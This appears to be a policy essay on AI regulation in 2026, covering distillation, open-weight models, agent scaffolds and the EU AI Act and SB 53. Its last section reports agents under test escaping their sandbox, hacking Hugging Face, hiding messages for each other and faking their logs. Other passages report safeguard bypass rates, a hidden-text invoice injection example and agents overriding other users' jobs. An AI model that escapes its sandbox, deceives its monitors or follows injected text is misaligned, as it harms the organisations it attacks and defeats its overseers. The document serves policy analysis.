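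The second claim is only partly right. In the worked example, the teacher's developer uses 7×10^20 operations to generate the training data on its own chips, which export controls don't restrict. The student's developer needs 2×10^21 operations for training, which 16 H100s at half their peak speed could finish in about three days, and no plausible chip control would prevent a run that small.

Chips matter much more for building a capable student model than for the distillation itself. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters. If it activates the same share of them as DeepSeek-V3 and was trained on the same amount of text, its pretraining would have taken about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, or about 3,800 H100s running at half their peak speed for three months. Experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers require additional chips.

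Chinese companies could use advanced American chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 imposes licensing requirements to restrict their access to large amounts of this computing power. The rule extends the controls from shipping a chip to using it remotely.

People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing. Z.AI's launch could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. These are forecasts from unnamed people, made within days of the rule, and Moonshot's assumes a complete cut-off. But they are consistent with the arithmetic. If distillation could replace a developer's own compute, losing that compute would not double the time between models.

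The companies can also adapt. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes how the crackdown on distillation and the chip rule arrived together, so it will be hard to tell which one caused a later delay.

Distillation also makes the student's progress depend on the teacher's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker models to distil from. A developer can have a similar effect by keeping a model private. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

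## Which rules stop working when frontier-level weights are open?

Most of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude publish the weights of their own models. But several duties in AI law depend on the developer still being able to watch how people use a model, repair its safeguards or shut it off.

DeepSeek-R1 brought open weights close to the best closed models in January 2025. Nathan Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists the main releases since then, including OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in June and August 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. At launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).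 The French company Mistral published Large 4 that autumn, and Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a general index of ability and calculated how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

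Raschka also measured the gap on the day each model's weights came out. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. The gap did not narrow steadily across these releases.

Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in its assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026).

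| Measured by | Tests | Open model | Gap | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General index | Ergo | 177 days | 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General index | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Its release in June 2026 |
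| AISI | Long simulated attacks on networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | Its release in June 2026 |
| CAISI | General tests | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | Its release in June 2026 |
| CAISI | Cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | Its release in June 2026 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the dates, because a gap counted to the present grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between a closed model from March (157) and one from April (162). They warn that some scores are based on only a few tests. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so the gap at release was four to five months, close to the British and American results for GLM-5.2.

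The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity than in general ability, while CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. This is probably because developers can train towards a public benchmark, either deliberately or accidentally, when its questions have spread across the web.

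These measurements also include only closed models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the gap between open models and the laboratories' strongest internal models is presumably larger.

Models only a few months apart in general ability can also differ greatly in one dangerous skill. In July 2026, the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 software-attack tasks. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A month later, Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. The two results may be scored differently, but they suggest that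 such a difference can shrink quickly.

### What a developer can still do after release

According to AISI, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor every user, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses in them, control who has access, or withdraw the model. AI laws rely on most of these abilities.

A developer that runs its own model can log requests, use classifiers to flag dangerous ones and ban the people who send them. After releasing the weights, it can do this only for customers of its own service. A company that hosts another developer's open model could do the same for its customers if a law required it to. Such a law would reach many ordinary users, because serving a strong model to the public takes a lot of hardware. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions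 three days after launching Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. When weights are public, other companies with more chips can meet that demand, and regulators can find large hosts much more easily than individual users.

Small users need far less hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model of 750 billion parameters, the size of the one Z.AI built GLM-5.4 on, fills 750 gigabytes. That fits in the memory of ten H100 chips, fewer than the 16 that MIRI's proposed treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. Renting costs even less. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with $85 for a comparable Claude model. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 each. Rules that require developers to monitor use therefore no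 longer work, and rewording them would not help, because a developer can't see what happens on a stranger's machine. Requiring hosts to monitor use can still work against large-scale misuse.

Rules for withdrawing a model fail more completely. The EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, though only the copies they controlled. The developer of an open model can delete the files from its own site, ask download platforms to do the same and close its paid service, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working.

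Lawmakers could replace the power to recall a model with a required waiting period before its weights are released. Some developers already wait. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing its weights. During the wait, the developer still controls the model and can cancel the release, and a legislature could lengthen the period if it proved too short.

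Repairing safeguards also depends on control of the model. A developer can fix a weakness in a closed model for every user at once, but with an open model it can only publish a better version, and anyone can keep using the old one. People may also remove the new version's safeguards. AISI says that those with access to the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

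Tests of recent open models show how little protection their safeguards gave to begin with:

- AISI's testers found that safeguards hardly hindered their work on recent open models.
- The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.
- CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison, though the model seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models.
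- At Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but the other three results support the same conclusion. CAISI's test understates the problem because it measured only how well the safeguards resist cleverly worded requests. CAISI adds that people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards do on such a test.

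Z.AI had planned to strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards during the two-week delay and to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. Both the Anthropic test and Epoch AI's Firefox attacks came after the weights were public, so the delay did not achieve much. A duty to keep safeguards effective after release does not work for open weights. AISI thinks that combining several measures, including changes to how developers train models, could reduce the risk, but that none guarantees safety. Measures at the training stage have a clear advantage because users cannot unlock an ability that the model never learned and would have to teach the model that ability themselves.

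Incident reporting is less badly damaged. The developer of an open model can still report what it hears from victims, journalists or researchers, but it has no logs to help it detect incidents itself. One of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 also involves unauthorised access to a model's weights, which cannot happen when everyone has permission to download them. But SB 53 also requires the state to set up a channel for the public to report incidents, which works whether the weights are open or closed. The reporting rules still need to change, and a legislature could require companies that host open models to report incidents as well. Reporting would still miss an attack by someone using a private copy if the victim never learns which model the attacker used.

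Duties that apply before release hold up best. Publishing weights counts as deployment under SB 53, so a large developer whose model is above the compute threshold must report on its risk assessment by the day it releases the weights. For an open model, that assessment should cover the model without its safeguards, because some users will run it without them.

The US government's voluntary review of new models would also take place before release, but it does not cover open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. If that is right, the review leaves out the models for which checks before release matter most.

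### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU act exempts providers of general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from drawing up technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also do not need a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

To count as open source under the EU's rules, a model's provider must publish its parameters, architecture and instructions for use, and must not make money from it, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The law firm Slaughter and May says a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large companies to obtain a further licence once they pass a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences contain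 the second restriction, so a model can have open weights without being open source in the EU's sense.

The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the most strictly regulated class. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers of these models must notify the Commission and keep them safe and secure, even if they are open source. This limit is sensible because publishing a model's weights and architecture gives other companies much of the information that the documentation would have, but does nothing to reduce the harm the model can do.

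The limit depends on the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission designates a model by hand. DeepSeek-R1 was well below that figure. Raschka's catalogue labels Ergo as having about 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Using the standard estimate for pretraining compute, it would reach 10^25 FLOP after:

10^25 / (6 × 55 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^13 tokens

That is 30 trillion tokens, about twice as much text as DeepSeek used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Later stages of training also count, so Ergo could be above or below the threshold. The developer of the most capable American open-weight model might therefore have to meet the Commission's full set of safety requirements or almost none.

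The act also does little to adapt the safety duties to open weights. A provider in the strictest class must protect its model against theft, which is pointless after publication, and must report serious incidents that it may never hear about. It can assess and reduce the model's risks before release, but others can undo that work. The Commission normally treats someone who modifies a model as a provider once the modification uses a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals almost certainly takes far less, so perhaps nobody has a duty to assess the altered model.

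### The American export rule

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued an export rule that regulated only closed weights, as its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. There is little point in restricting exports of those models when foreigners can download a better one for free.

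Each improvement in open models would therefore have raised the control's threshold without a new government decision, which answers the pacing objection. The Commerce Department began withdrawing the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody has seen how well the design works. The Bureau's Federal Register record (2025) lists a planned rescission.

If the models below all took more than 10^26 operations to train and the government had adopted Raschka's index, Fable 5.1, released at the start of September 2026, would have needed an export licence for 64 days, until Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on 4 November. Fable 5.2, which scored higher, would have stayed under control. If the government had used Epoch AI's cyber index instead, GLM-5.3's release in August would have ended the licence requirement for the closed model from March that scored 157, after about five months. Mythos Preview, which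 scored 165 in April, would still need a licence.

The choice of index would therefore have decided which models companies could export. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a company could classify its own model using the government's guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask the Bureau to decide. A company that classified its own model would have had reason to choose the test on which the best open model did well.

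The design also gave foreign developers some control over American policy. A Chinese company would have ended the licence requirement for Fable 5.1 by publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. American developers could have escaped the rule by publishing their weights, even those of the most dangerous model in the world, because public weights were exempt at any level of ability. The compute condition would have excluded most of the Claude models of 2026, regardless of their scores. The moving trigger could have kept the rule applied to the right closed models, but the 10^26 figure in the compute condition would have had to change.

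### How much risk a release adds

Open weights have benefits. AISI points out that a hospital or company can run an open model without sending its data to anyone else, that the developer cannot change or discontinue it, and that some safety research needs access to the weights. Whether a release is worth the risk depends on how much additional harm it makes possible.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defends a sceptical view of the risk. He wrote in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that caused alarm in April, and that little public evidence of harm had appeared more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. He argued that if Mythos Preview had leaked, cyberattacks would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine". He also stressed that finding a flaw is one of several steps in an attack.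 The Firefox attack, for example, requires getting people to visit a malicious website.

After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert became nervous about his argument, though he largely stands by it. He doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and disruptive change in how companies maintain software. The October disclosures don't show whether he was right, because defenders also use AI to find flaws and report them. The quiet month before them doesn't show it either, because nobody keeps logs of what people do with downloaded copies, so an attack with GLM-5.3 may look like any other attack.

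How much a release helps attackers also depends on what they can already use. Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, which suggests that it added little for an attacker who wanted the most severe kind of attack. GLM-5.3 probably added more, because Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations and the attacks that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on Anthropic's other models. Once GLM-5.3 is public, however, blocking another open model of the same ability would achieve much less.

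The gap between closed and open models has some value for safety. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended testing the strongest closed models because it considered closed models good indicators of what open ones will later be able to do. The gap also gives defenders time. Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview in April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They had a little under five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. AISI estimated the cyber gap at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026, so defenders may have less time after the next such model.

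## Do agents move risk from the model to the system around it?

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides what to connect it to, and agents give customers much of that freedom with closed models too. A company can pay for access to a model, connect it to a bank account or patients' records, and leave it to work for hours, while the model's developer may know little about the set-up. Yet the American state laws and the EU's rules for general-purpose models put their duties on the developer.

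### What an agent adds

On its own, a language model only produces text. A scaffold, often called a harness, is software that turns that text into actions. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text the model reads, and prompts the model for the next step. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. The scaffold also determines which files and accounts the model can reach, what information it keeps between tasks, and whether it can hand work to other agents.

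An agent that takes more steps has more chances to make a mistake. If it makes a serious mistake in one step out of 1,000 on average and nothing corrects it, a ten-step task goes wrong about 1% of the time and a thousand-step task about 63% of the time. The agent's tools and memory affect how much damage each mistake does.

Suppose a company uses one model in three different set-ups to handle its invoices. Over a year, fraudsters send it 500 invoices with hidden text that tells an AI to substitute their own bank account number. The model follows such text once in 1,000 times. The expected yearly loss is:

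L = n × p × (1 − c) × h

Here n is the number of fraudulent invoices, p is the chance that the model follows the hidden text, c is the share of the resulting errors that a person catches, and h is the cost of an error that nobody catches.

In the first set-up, an employee pastes invoices into a chat window, reads the model's summaries, catches nine out of ten errors and makes the payments. In the second, an agent pays the invoices itself, each for $20,000. In the third, the agent also updates the company's list of suppliers' account numbers, and one false entry diverts 40 payments before anyone notices.

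| Set-up | n × p | c | h | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | 0.5 | 0.9 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent that pays invoices | 0.5 | 0 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Agent that also edits supplier records | 0.5 | 0 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| The same agent, if a person approves each edit | 0.5 | 0.9 | $800,000 | $40,000 |

The developer can change only p. Halving p would halve the loss in every row and for every other customer. But the 400-fold difference between the chat window and the most powerful agent comes entirely from c and h, which depend on the agent's builder and the company using it. A test of the model alone would measure p, so its result would be the same for all four rows.

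### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, from the evaluator METR. It is the time skilled people need for tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the method. Researchers gave people and agents the same 170 tasks, then fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people needed. Each agent they tested was a model together with a scaffold.

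*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR (2026) explained in January that the 27-hour figure describes how much human labour an agent can replace, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift individual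 horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Agents do worse on work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts extrapolated from METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These results are a good reason to doubt that agents will soon be able to run whole research projects. They are less reassuring about hacking, because an agent can easily check whether an attack has worked.

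METR (2026) also tested how much of the horizon comes from the scaffold. In February, it compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples, or about half. GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. The test covered two models, and METR's versions of the commercial products had some flaws. But if the engineering behind those products were the main source of the horizon, they should have shown some advantage.

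### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger scaffold effects when they analysed public results for 18 models on tests ranging from programming to web browsing. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one designed for the task gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Scaffolds also explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after the researchers controlled for price and benchmark. Controlling for price probably understates the models' contribution, because stronger models usually cost more. The researchers also warn that the specialised scaffolds may suit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere.

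Most comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once, so they can't separate the effect of a scaffold from chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and then repeated runs without changing anything. On the hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were within five points, while pass rates ranged from about 70% for the weakest model to about 94% for the strongest. But one scaffold trailed the others by eight to nine points with a Qwen model and beat one of them by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

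Scaffolds may also matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% to 53.6% of the tasks on a software benchmark, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found a 9.5-point gap between two scaffolds running Opus 4.5. *Mingbird* (2026) also cites an experiment on GAIA, a test for general assistants, in which the same model's scores differed by up to 28 points.

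These studies measure ability, and there is less evidence on whether a scaffold changes how safely a model behaves. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking conduct rules in five scaffolds. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy, so its error rate nearly tripled. It ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last with the policy search. For one of the DeepSeek models, the scaffold made no significant difference.

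By contrast, a much larger study by Gringras, cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), found only small scaffold effects on safety benchmarks once the question format stayed the same. It collected 62,808 results from six leading models in four configurations. The two findings may be compatible, because a safety benchmark usually puts everything the model needs in the question, whereas the banking agent sometimes had to find the rule before it could follow it.

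### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, which is already over the $100,000 limit for the whole group.

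In one version, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. Each arrangement ran about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. Neither a model's ability nor its result on one task predicted how much less safely a team would behave than a single agent on another task.

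Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, found fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix those they found. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours. The researchers had told it how each run ended, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

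Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Making one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification for the team. Replacing the team with a single agent gave a gain of 24 points.

All those agents worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and share a limited resource. Its 77 scenarios involve a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. They compared one agent serving everyone with a team that had one agent per person. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent sharing out the computing budget achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared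 with 30% for the team. The study measured how well the group's needs were met, so these results concern safety only indirectly, though in the clinic a failure could mean that an urgent patient missed a deadline.

The choice of model still mattered greatly within the same set-up. In the computing scenarios, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did.

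### Who has the duties

The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems. Under its recitals, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, so an agent is a system. The system's "provider" is whoever puts it on the market or into service under their own name, and its "deployer" is anyone who uses it professionally. California's SB 53 has no equivalent of either role for companies that build on another firm's model.

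| Role | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Documentation; for the strictest class, also risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | Release report and incident reports; for large developers, also a safety framework |
| Maker of the system | For high-risk uses, risk management, automatic logging and a design that allows human oversight | None |
| Organisation using the system | For high-risk uses, following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee it and keeping logs | None |

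If a software firm builds an agent on somebody else's model and sells it under its own name, the firm is the provider of the system, and the model's developer remains responsible for the model. The developer must give the firm enough documentation to understand the model's abilities and limits. The firm becomes a provider of the model only if it modifies the model. The Commission's test for such modifications depends on training compute, and building a scaffold uses none, even if the scaffold adds a lot of ability.

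The firm's own duties depend on what the agent is for. The act lists sorting job applications as a high-risk use, but not paying a company's invoices. The agent in the worked example could therefore gain control of the supplier records, raising the expected loss to 40 times that of an agent that only pays, without triggering any high-risk duties. If a customer later used a general-purpose agent to sort job applications, Article 25 would make the customer the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of that role.

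Ansari cites Kontosis's finding that the act largely leaves open who is responsible for harm at the deployment stage. Paliskara's scenarios are hard to resolve under the act. If five holidaymakers' agents make a bad group booking, each agent has its own provider, but nobody is the provider of the group. The holidaymakers are not deployers either, because the act's definition excludes personal use.

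The act's rules for models take some account of agents. Its recitals say that systemic risk depends partly on a model's autonomy and access to tools, and the Commission may consider both when deciding whether to put a model in the strictest class. SB 53 also covers some harm by agents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute. But the duty to assess that risk still falls on the model's developer, who may never see the other software.

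### Are rules for models obsolete?

Ansari argues that an agent's capability lies "in the scaffolding as much as the model". If so, rules that apply only to models would miss half of what they need to cover. For the strongest models, the evidence on ability mostly contradicts Ansari's claim. METR found no clear gain from specialised scaffolds, and in Liu and Han's tests the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold. A scaffold can make a mediocre model noticeably better or cheaper, but there is little sign that it can turn one into a frontier model.

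Defenders of model-level rules can add that a few companies supply much of the market. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that Claude Code would write over 20% of public changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, by the end of 2026. Anthropic makes both the model and the scaffold, so a rule for developers could cover the whole agent. Gundlach and colleagues expect such concentration to increase because a developer can train its model inside its own scaffold, while outsiders cannot. But Liu and Han found only a small advantage of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about two points higher in Claude Code than in the other scaffolds.

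The market is less concentrated among users of cheaper models. Liu and Han report that the second, third and fourth most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were all Chinese in the month to 20 September 2026. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, but a rule for three or four American developers would not cover the agents they build with those Chinese models.

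The claim of obsolescence is stronger for behaviour than for ability. The sepsis gap of 59 points appeared in a model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and testing the single agent would not have revealed it. The worked example also shows that knowing exactly how often a model follows fraudulent instructions is not enough to work out how much money an agent could lose.

### Duties for systems

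Permission limits address the harm from mistakes most directly, and they can work without improvements to the model. In Paliskara's group orders, agents often paid before reading messages from the others. Of the failed Opus 5 orders, 45.5% succeeded when rerun without changes, and 73.1% succeeded when the ordering software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. The limit was part of the shared platform, so a law could require the platform's operator to impose it even when the agents have different makers.

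Logs can show which agent did what. The sepsis researchers could detect diffusion of responsibility only because they had every agent's transcript. The EU already requires logs for high-risk systems, and extending that requirement to agents that can spend money or change records would cover the invoice example. But a log kept by a dishonest operator is weak evidence, and Ansari notes that such an operator could also lie about which model it runs.

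With an agent identifier, a website or another agent could see that it is dealing with an AI, and who is responsible for it. This would help the clinic or the group-booking site trace a harmful action to the agent's maker or user. Criminals would leave the identifier out, so it would work only if important services refused unidentified agents. Checking identities would also be difficult because, as Ansari points out, know-your-customer checks suit a few large customers renting chips for training better than enormous numbers of small, automated requests.

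The evidence for a duty to name a safety lead is promising but uneven. Naming a lead was the most effective single change in the sepsis experiment, but results varied between models. In Paliskara's experiments, a lead agent helped teams share a computing budget, but letting only a lead agent complete group orders did no better than running them again. The lead in all these tests was an AI agent, so they don't show how well a human lead would do, though a law would more naturally require a human.

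Regulating every company that builds an agent would be a large burden, since many are small. Ansari cites Williams and colleagues, who recommend starting with voluntary guidance for these companies and duties for the developers whose models they use. A lighter approach would base duties on the agent's permissions, so a firm whose agent only drafts text would have none.

### The model as the regulated unit

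The model has remained a workable unit to regulate for a law aimed at the developers of the most capable AI. Ability still comes mostly from the model, and scaffolds rarely change which models are strongest enough to matter when such a law covers only a handful of developers.

A law that aims to prevent harm from agents cannot rely only on rules about the model. A chat window and an agent with access to supplier records can run on the same weights, so no model threshold can separate them. Legislators also need criteria for the system, such as its use or permissions.

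Testing a model once before release works better than the pacing objection suggests, at least for dangerous abilities, but some of the tests need to change. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between scaffolds in ranking the same models ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing research, where 1 is complete agreement. A developer should therefore test a model in several scaffolds and use the best result, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest for measuring maximum ability. It doesn't need to repeat the tests after every scaffold update. Popular scaffolds get more than two new versions a day, but Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain. Retesting makes more sense when an agent gains new permissions or starts working in a team. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases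 a substantially modified model, so a legislature could add a similar condition for agents.

Tests before release cannot cover agents that first interact after they are sold, however the rule is worded. Nobody can list the combinations in advance, and the sepsis and news results show that a team of agents' behaviour on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on the next. That leaves limits on what agents may do and monitoring while they work.

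## Why did California's law not cover the Hugging Face break-in?

AI agents can cause harm before a company sells them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but the state office that receives incident reports concluded that OpenAI did not have to file one.

### What happened

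OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that, to get an accurate result, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the test.

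The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Two models carried them out, only one of which had been publicly released. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI took longer to connect the attack with its own test and published its account on 21 July.

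In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published an independent investigation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

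The news led Anthropic to check 141,000 of its own test logs, and it found three cases in which somebody had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet and Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the models had treated these systems as part of the exercise and that no customer data was affected, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Meta then disclosed a similar case. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier case from May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Pho reports that SB 53 covered none of these cases.

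### The definition, clause by clause

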